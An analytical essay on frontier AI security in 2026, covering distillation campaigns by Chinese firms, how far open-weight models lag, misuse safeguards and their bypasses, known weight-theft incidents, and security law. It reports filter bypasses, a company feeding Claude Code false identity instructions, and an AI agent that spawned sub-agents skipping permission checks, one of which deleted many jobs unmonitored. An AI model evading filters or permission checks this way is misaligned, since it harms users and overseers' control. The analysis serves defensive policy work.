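In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to companies evading access restrictions to copy proprietary abilities, and call this the core of the six companies' strategy.

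The agencies describe several ways of getting access. Some requests went through resellers that hide the customer's identity, or through grey-market services known as "transfer stations", which get around American companies' bans on use from China. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When one route closed, software automatically switched to another. MiniMax also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instructions meant to convince it that it was a MiniMax product.

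Parts of the accusation are imprecise. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the alleged period still ended before either release. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that companies can use without a transfer station.

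Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. China later warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). China did not deny in either response that Chinese companies use distillation, and Reuters found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents.

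The more important dispute is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.14 per cent of the seven trillion Alibaba used to train its small Qwen2 model, so distilled answers cannot have supplied most of the text these models learned from. The answers could still matter a great deal, because developers use much less text in the last stages of training, when they teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

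The timing of Kimi K3 also supports this. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Fable 5's release on 9 June and Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July. In five weeks, a company could add skills to a mostly finished model, but could hardly build one with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips that are subject to export controls. If he is right, some of the catching-up was due to those chips.

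On this evidence, it is safer to call distillation one of several factors that help competitors catch up. It probably helps companies that could already build a good model close the last part of the gap faster.

American companies can make distillation more expensive. The agencies advise them to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that one person could not plausibly use up. They also suggest subtly worsening the answers given to suspected distillers. However, the Chinese companies already test answers for this, and an honest customer with unusual habits might get bad answers without knowing why. Martindale adds that a developer can buy records of conversations from ordinary customers, whose accounts would not look suspicious.

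### How far behind the open-weight models are

Even without theft or distillation, a guarded model loses its advantage once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Researchers usually estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by scoring an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that reached the same score, and counting the time between them.

Raschka measures how far open models lag using a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag then grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. If a better open model appeared every 100 days and always started 64 days behind, the lag would average 114 days.

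Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports the same figure, four months, from Epoch AI's index. Mozilla also makes its own estimate from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, measured in human working time. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models lag by 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months. Mozilla finds that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a small error in either doubling time would change that date a lot.

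The lag seems longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It matched one nearly seven months older on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

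Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model by then, GLM-5.3, scored between two OpenAI models from March and April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Moonshot's newest model performed about as well as a closed model from June, and concluded that the gap had broadly held.

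CAISI gives one of the longest estimates, about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures, using a statistical method similar to those examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
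| Mozilla, September 2026 | General ability (Epoch's index) and length of tasks | 4 to 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |

The choice of test matters. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI's overall figure for the same model was eight months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that no single set of tests can compare models from different years, because each test suits the period when it was designed. Two models that both get nearly full marks on an old test will look equal even if one is much better.

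With those reservations, the best estimate of the lead for late 2026 is three to four months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. A stolen copy of a newly released model would stay ahead of anything that can be freely downloaded for the same length of time.

Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the clearest comparison because both kinds of test covered the same model. When its weights were released, it was about two months behind in general ability but about five months behind in hacking. We would expect this difference if distillation speeds up the copying of skills that American companies sell but not of those they block. However, the two tests may measure progress differently, and five months is a short delay.

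### The models that nobody can buy

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and nobody outside the companies regularly measures the gap between private and public models. That gap matters more for theft than any lag in the table. Stealing a released model puts a thief a few months at most ahead of the open-weight models, and stealing an unreleased one adds the time before its release.

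Suppose Chinese developers are three months behind the best public American model. If the company that made it has had a better model in private for one month, its real lead is four months, and if for six months, nine. Until the company sells access to the private model, nobody outside can distil it, so a rival can take only the weights and the methods. Guarding the weights therefore preserves the most lead when a company keeps its best model for its own research, as the draft SL5 standard assumes.

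Private models matter even more to a developer's lead over other American companies. In October, Mantell and Stewart found Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch's general index, with another OpenAI model one point behind. Judging by public models, neither company had a lead over the other to protect, so any lead that either could use for safety work must have come from something it had not released.

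If the lead were three months instead of four, reducing the chance of theft from 70 to 30 per cent would raise the expected time for safety work from 0.9 to 2.1 months.

Some months after releasing a model, companies could publish the date when an internal version first reached the same scores. This would greatly reduce the uncertainty about how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could confirm the date, and rivals would learn little from it about how the company built the model. If internal models turned out to be only weeks ahead, securing the weights would add little to a developer's lead.

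Researchers could measure the effect of distillation by training one copy of an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers and another copy on an equal amount of text from other sources, then comparing their scores. They could then convert the difference into months of ordinary progress. A company that withheld a model from sale would provide a further test. If rivals matched that model as quickly as they match models they can query, then neither distillation nor withholding the model had made much difference.

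The value of protecting insights is the hardest to establish, because a company cannot always tell whether a rival stole a method or discovered it independently. But it can keep a dated list of its secret methods and record when each appears in someone else's paper or product. If most appear within six months, the restrictions at ISL4 and ISL5 would be a heavy burden to accept for such a short delay.

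## Can misuse be prevented among people who have ordinary access?

Most people who want to misuse a frontier model don't need to steal it, because they can open an account or use someone else's. Google DeepMind's plan against misuse (Shah et al., 2025) aims to keep malicious people from getting enough help to cause severe harm, so one harmful answer would not defeat it. The plan relies on several layers of defence.

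### Testing for dangerous abilities

A developer first gives a model tasks that resemble the steps of a serious attack, to check whether it has reached one of the developer's capability thresholds. If the model scores low enough, the developer can argue that it needs no special safeguards.

Developers can no longer easily make this argument for their best models. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company cannot give the same assurance about its current models. Testing has also become less reliable,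 because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

### Removing a skill from an open model

Ideally, a developer would remove a dangerous ability from a model. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a good way to do this, and that removal might damage too many legitimate uses.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving cyberattack material out of the text and practice exercises used to train it. The company kept general programming material. It planned to publish the model's weights, and said it did not want to release any that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

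On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the material therefore prevented 9.5 points of a 57.5-point rise, or about a sixth. Most of the rest probably came from better programming and reasoning, since someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it.

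The precautions also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If the additional failures were on the hardest tasks, the loss could matter more than the scores show. But the UK AI Security Institute found in December that K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept from the public partly because of its hacking skills.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it on the missing material, much of which is public, so the 81 per cent is the least a capable user could get from K3.1 Pro. Removing training material should work better for knowledge that is rare and has few other uses, such as an unusual laboratory method for making a pathogen. Hacking is close to the worst case for this method because it overlaps so much with a skill that developers want to sell.

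### Refusals and filters

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. This works only if the model can recognise the harm, and some harmful projects consist of innocent-looking steps. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotations and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. In reports to a superior, the manager described the scheme as a way around European trade controls, but most of the requests looked like ordinary office work.

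Filters, also called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers while someone is using the main model. A filter estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the cut-off score for blocking it. A lower cut-off stops more attackers but also blocks more innocent customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some hacking-related requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

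Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The discovery prompted the American export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model in June. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same, so the bypass gave attackers little new capability.

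Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. At the end of June, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. However, the 99 per cent figure covers only one known technique, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

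Even an accurate filter stops many more honest people than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10 million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly stops 1 per cent of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

Fable 5's biology filters show how often safeguards can block legitimate requests. When the filters stop a request, a weaker model answers instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these switches fell by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests after the company changed the filters in August. More than four-fifths of the blocks had therefore fallen on requests that Anthropic later decided to allow. The 85 per cent figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the looser filters miss. People can now more easily ask about symptoms or laboratory results, but *Anthropic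 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters still block work such as virology and toxicology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

Shah and colleagues would test these safeguards using red teams that know how the defences work, much as RAND would test a company's security. They acknowledge that such tests measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, and that researchers do not yet know how to turn this into an estimate of overall risk.

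Developers also lack an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is, though Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily someone could find or obtain it. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first of these, and a government using such a scale might have left Fable 5 on sale.

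### Who may use the model

A developer can also reserve its models' most dangerous abilities for people it trusts. Poireault (2026), in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, describes how Anthropic introduced two products built on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of selected partners for defensive security work.

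This arrangement depends on knowing who the users are. Someone who steals a customer's access key can use the model as that customer, and the company may blame the key's owner for what the thief does. One activist hacked organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The keys came from customers' own systems, so stricter identity checks when people open accounts would not have stopped this.

Restricting the strongest models seems to have worked better. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortion group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. In another case, a researcher was planning to adapt bird flu viruses to mammals, and Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its better models for the work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's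 weakest models, which the company thinks gave only limited, mostly clerical help.

### What monitoring has found

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that the other layers miss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how, in September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. By August 2026 Anthropic had found criminals and lone activists working in much the same way. AI agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and collected data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

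| Who used Claude | Main targets | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, apparently linked to the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Took email records from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Software companies and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider, and gained full control of another victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
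| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Stole student and citizen records, and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month |
| A French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Took about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions |

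Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but in these cases the users had already stolen data. The bans also did not always keep users out. In May 2026 the company closed accounts belonging to a service that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, including some who planned to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The operator returned within days. The service also began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, so customers blocked by one developer's strict filters can go to another. Anthropic does not claim that the virologists intended harm.

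Filters depend partly on account bans, because people can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Closing the account after ten attempts reduces the chance to about 10 per cent, but opening nine more accounts would bring it back to 63 per cent.

These cases show that states and criminals use commercial models in real attacks. They are weaker evidence of how much the models help, because a company can see what an attacker asked for but not what the attacker could have done without the model. They also cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 67.3 per cent of 832 misused accounts were used to write malware, but more sophisticated attackers may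 avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open models or other companies' models.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, though Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of the nine months covered. Attackers may also have needed more time to learn how to misuse it, and Anthropic may have needed more time to detect the misuse.

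### Holding back new models

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause pushed back some launches and is separate from the company's delay in training its next model. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

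The decision to withhold the model is a useful admission that models can improve faster than the filters meant to contain them. It is also the surest way to prevent misuse by customers, who cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. But the model's weights still exist, and thieves have more reason to steal a model that nobody can buy. During such a pause, preventing misuse by outsiders depends almost entirely on security against theft.

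### What a thief leaves behind

Theft removes most of these defences at once, because most of them are outside the weights.

| Defence | Where it is | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Done before release | Tells the developer what the thief now has, but stops nothing |
| Removing training material | In the weights | The thief has to teach the model the missing skill |
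| Training to refuse | In the weights | The thief can cheaply train it away |
| Filters | Separate programs | Gone |
| Identity checks and restricted access | The developer's service | Gone |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer's service | Gone |

Fable 5 relies on its outer layers to withhold abilities that Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so someone who stole its weights would get those abilities too. A developer that relies on filters to sell a dangerous model safely therefore needs better security than one whose model is harmless. Removing training material is the only one of these defences that might hinder a thief much, and Moonshot's result suggests that it would not greatly hinder one who wanted to use the model for hacking.

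Misuse can also lead to theft. The extortion group that wanted an unreleased Claude model used AI agents to attack AI companies, and switched to using its victims' access keys once it had them. If a developer fails to prevent misuse of its current model, attackers can use that model to try to steal the next one.

### The people who need the same abilities

Restricting a model also keeps defenders from using it. Someone has to find a flaw in a program before fixing it, but Fable 5's filters block requests to find flaws because an attacker might make the same request. According to Anthropic, the behaviour that Amazon's researchers unlocked was routine defensive work. Amodei expects the same AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against the misuse of AI.

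Moonshot goes further, saying that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is unlikely to be among a company's trusted partners, and some foreign organisations may have to wait for access. When the American government began to relax its June restrictions, it first approved access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations.

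Equal access helps attackers more than defenders, however, because an attacker can use a new flaw as soon as the model finds it. A defender has to write a repair, test it and persuade everyone who uses the program to install it, which can take months or never happen. This is a reason to give defenders the model first. Mythos 5's original partners had it for just under five months before Moonshot published the weights of a model about as good at hacking. That is enough time to repair many important programs, but only if the partners also work on programs other than their own. As part of their plan against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose using AI to repair critical infrastructure quickly so that attackers who do get access can do less damage.

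The case for equal access is weaker in biology. A company can send out a software patch worldwide in a day, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Chikungunya, for example, still has no licensed treatment. A model that helped everyone equally with virology could let an attacker succeed years before researchers developed a cure.

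## Will companies protect their systems without being made to?

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the protection of their model weights to about the third of RAND's five security levels (SL3), although no American law required them to reach any particular level. Their security had been much worse. In 2024 researchers from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American agencies, talked to insiders at the leading AI companies, and The Washington Times (2024) called the security at some of them "pitiful". SL3 still does not keep out state attackers, and the steps beyond it slow research the most.

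### Where protection stands

The rating comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, which relied on two people familiar with the security reviews. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither had even fully reached SL3. According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

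Anthropic's objection is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, because an outsider can miss defences that operate inside a company's network. An outsider can just as easily miss weaknesses, however, and the objection hardly affects the main conclusion, which Anthropic had already conceded. In its August risk report, the company said its protections did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-day attacks. It added that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against these attackers, though Anthropic was investing heavily to reach it.

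Anthropic's February risk report had listed the exclusions in more detail. They were state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's definition of sophisticated insiders includes anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders. Because Anthropic's target leaves out the employees closest to the weights, the company is probably a little below SL3, which is roughly where the press reports put it.

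The same document lists ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and holders of powerful accounts must log in again every hour. Other controls limit how fast data can leave and reject stolen credentials used from an unapproved location. The August report had a similar list, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without revealing which six. So outsiders cannot tell how completely Anthropic applies the controls.

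Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, whose security varies. (It already sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly.) Attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or distil its models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

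Less is public about OpenAI's technical controls, but the press has described how several companies guard against spies. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, put turnstiles in its offices and separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter.

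### The known incidents

| When | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Meta | Someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with approved researchers |
| 2023 | OpenAI | A hacker got into the internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology |
| January 2024 | Mistral | An employee of a customer with early access leaked a compressed copy of a model |
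| April 2026 | Anthropic | Contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use unreleased models |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Three security researchers in India broke in with the help of Anthropic's Claude |

Weights got out in only two of these cases, and both times the developer had already given them to someone else. The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and neither of the 2026 incidents in the table is known to have involved one.

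The contractors in the Anthropic case exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the general public. They had access for about two weeks before Anthropic found out, and Anthropic then cut it off within 90 minutes. The contractors did not reach the model's weights or any customer data.

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes the break-in at OpenAI by three researchers from a small firm called Hacktron. They had far fewer resources than the criminal syndicates that SL3 should keep out. This does not contradict OpenAI's rating, because a company can guard its weights at SL3 and leave other systems less secure. But a state could use those weaker systems as a starting point for further attacks, or search them for algorithmic insights.

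Spies may also try to get a job at an AI company or listen in on its conversations. According to Constantin, someone planted a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that states or competitors might pressure staff after they were hired.

### Why the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence

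The public hears of a theft only if someone notices and reveals it. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If companies notice half of all thefts and announce half of those they notice, three-quarters of thefts stay secret. The observer should then lower the estimate only to 33 per cent on learning that no company has announced a theft. If companies noticed 90 per cent of thefts and announced 90 per cent of those, the estimate would fall to 11 per cent.

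Companies may miss many faults in their own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, because of a fault, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the work of contractors who rate the model's answers from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, which hid the fault's effects. This fault concerned misuse, but a thief could exploit the same weakness by disabling an alarm and its log together.

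In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the additional agents. It found out only because the jobs had disappeared, whereas a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

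Companies also don't disclose some incidents publicly. OpenAI told its employees about the messaging intrusion in April 2023, but the public learned of it from *The New York Times* more than a year later. A government that had stolen a model would have even less reason to announce the theft, since the victim might then fix the weakness it had used.

There is some indirect evidence against widespread theft. Six Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to distil American models, according to the American agencies that accused them in September. They would have had much less reason to buy billions of words of a model's answers if they already had its weights, which suggests that they did not have stolen copies of those models. This is weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, which might keep a stolen model for its own use.

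### What companies will pay for

The incentive argument predicts that companies will protect themselves up to the point where more security costs them more than it saves them, even if it would still benefit everyone else. A company that considers only its own interests will buy a protection if

c < d × L

where c is the cost, including any delay to research, d is how much the protection reduces the chance of theft, and L is what a theft would cost the company. Suppose a measure costs $5 billion and reduces the chance of theft by 40 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the measure is worth $4 billion to it, and it will not buy. If the theft would also do $50 billion of damage to other people, the measure is worth $24 billion to society as a whole.

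The companies' behaviour fits this prediction fairly well. Turnstiles, vetting, former intelligence officers and a second person's approval cost money but delay most research very little. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks the companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. Outsiders can't easily check this, because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on protecting weights.

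But companies might also stop at SL3 because they do not yet know how to do better. A company cannot buy secure AI chips if no manufacturer makes them. The rating alone therefore doesn't show whether a company is unwilling or unable to go further.

A better test is whether companies take measures that are available but inconvenient. They can already give fewer people access to the weights and pay for the research and construction that SL5 will need. AI Lab Watch says companies should prepare to switch to SL5 quickly, which suggests a similar test. A company that is only waiting for better technology should be ordering prototypes and preparing sites, while one that is unwilling to pay would probably do little until a government or a theft forced it to.

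### What the training delay cost

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is the clearest recent example of a company giving up time for security. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" and says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project take a different view. Lifland and his colleagues there modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length. The two views are compatible, because researchers can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments while a large training run waits, and much of that work will still be useful when the run begins.

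If the forecasters are right, the delay is weaker evidence that a company will make large sacrifices. But if they are right, a company can also take six weeks to improve its security without losing much progress, which weakens the excuse that it would lose too much by stopping. How much Anthropic gives up will depend on what it does in January if the new protections are not ready.

Anthropic has made other sacrifices. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to alignment and safety. These steps mainly address what the models might do, so they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would make sacrifices to protect against spies.

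The delay shows that the simple incentive argument is incomplete. Some executives care about harm to other people, and Anthropic also wants customers, employees and governments to see it as careful. But Anthropic's caution doesn't protect its rivals' models, so under a voluntary policy, security depends on the least willing company with a model worth stealing.

### Four ways to govern security

Governments can leave security to the companies, help those that ask, require companies to disclose what they do, or set a standard and enforce it.

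Under self-regulation, companies can change their rules quickly, and the people who understand the systems decide how to protect them. But self-regulation gives companies no financial reason to prevent the harm that a theft would do to others.

Government help reduces the cost of security. Rosen wants governments to give companies classified assessments of the threats they face and specialised expertise they cannot hire. A warning about a particular foreign operation might prevent a theft with almost no disruption to research. But help cannot do much for a company that does not want it, and governments have security problems of their own. The Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that the model got into almost all of the classified systems "not in weeks but in hours".

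Requiring companies to disclose their security measures may raise L, because customers and investors can then punish a company that is careless or breaks its word. This works best if outsiders can understand and check what the company publishes. A general promise of strong protection is of little use to them, but a detailed description may help an attacker.

Enforced standards change companies' incentives most, because a company that refuses to pay for security may be fined or have to stop selling its model. They also apply to every domestic competitor at once. The right security level is hard to choose, because SL3 would require little more than OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and nobody can yet meet SL5. A regulator also needs inspectors who understand these systems well enough to tell whether a company has secured them or only completed the paperwork.

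### What the law requires

| Law | Protection of weights | Reporting a theft | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights | Within 15 days, but only if it leads to death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must publish and follow their safety plans, from January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
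| European Union, AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the places that hold them | Without undue delay if the incident is serious; five days under a voluntary code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United States, federal | No required level | No rule specific to weights | None specific to weights |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, does not require a particular level of security. A company can decide that protection against criminals is enough, publish that decision and comply by keeping to it. The law still has some value, because a company can no longer quietly abandon a protection it has promised. But the law's reporting rule does little to reveal thefts, because a foreign agency could copy a model and use it in secret for years without causing any injury that someone could trace to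 the theft.

New York's law, signed in December 2025, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reports and a state office to oversee developers. In the example above, the protection cost $1 billion more than it was worth to the company, and a $1 million fine would close a thousandth of that gap. The bad publicity might matter more than the fine. The future of both laws is also uncertain, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

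The European Union comes closest to an enforced standard. Its AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in annual turnover would be $1.5 billion. That would close the $1 billion gap only if the company thought it had at least a two-thirds chance of paying the fine.

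But "adequate" is vague, and the code of practice that accompanies the law lets each company set its own security goal. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect. Anthropic has signed the code, so the Commission could reasonably ask how a goal that covers insiders fits with protections that do not cover the employees closest to the weights. It could also ask whether Anthropic should expect attacks by Chinese spies, given its public warnings about Chinese espionage. If the Commission takes a strict view, the law could push companies towards SL4 even though it does not mention that level.

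When a company that has signed the code discovers a serious breach in which someone has taken model weights, it has five days to report it, even if nobody has yet come to harm. These reports would also make the public record more informative if the Commission eventually published what it learned from them, but they would not cover thefts that companies fail to detect.

American federal law mostly punishes theft rather than requiring companies to prevent it. Trade-secret law protects an owner only if it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, which gives companies a reason to adopt basic precautions but not to build defenses against a foreign intelligence service. The government came closer to regulating security in January 2025, when it issued export rules covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, with security conditions for storing them abroad. It dropped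 those rules in May, before companies had to comply.

A 2026 executive order created a way for the government to examine advanced models for up to a month before release. According to the Associated Press, participation is voluntary and the examination covers national security risks from the models. The examination might persuade a company to delay a dangerous product, but the order does not require the company to guard the model's weights during the delay.

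Stock-market rules may have more effect on disclosure. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule should apply to Anthropic now that it has sold shares to the public. The theft of its best model would probably be material and have to be reported, although the government can delay the announcement for national security reasons. The rule is designed to protect shareholders, so it could fail to cover a theft that endangered the public without hurting the company's business.

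### When companies ask for rules

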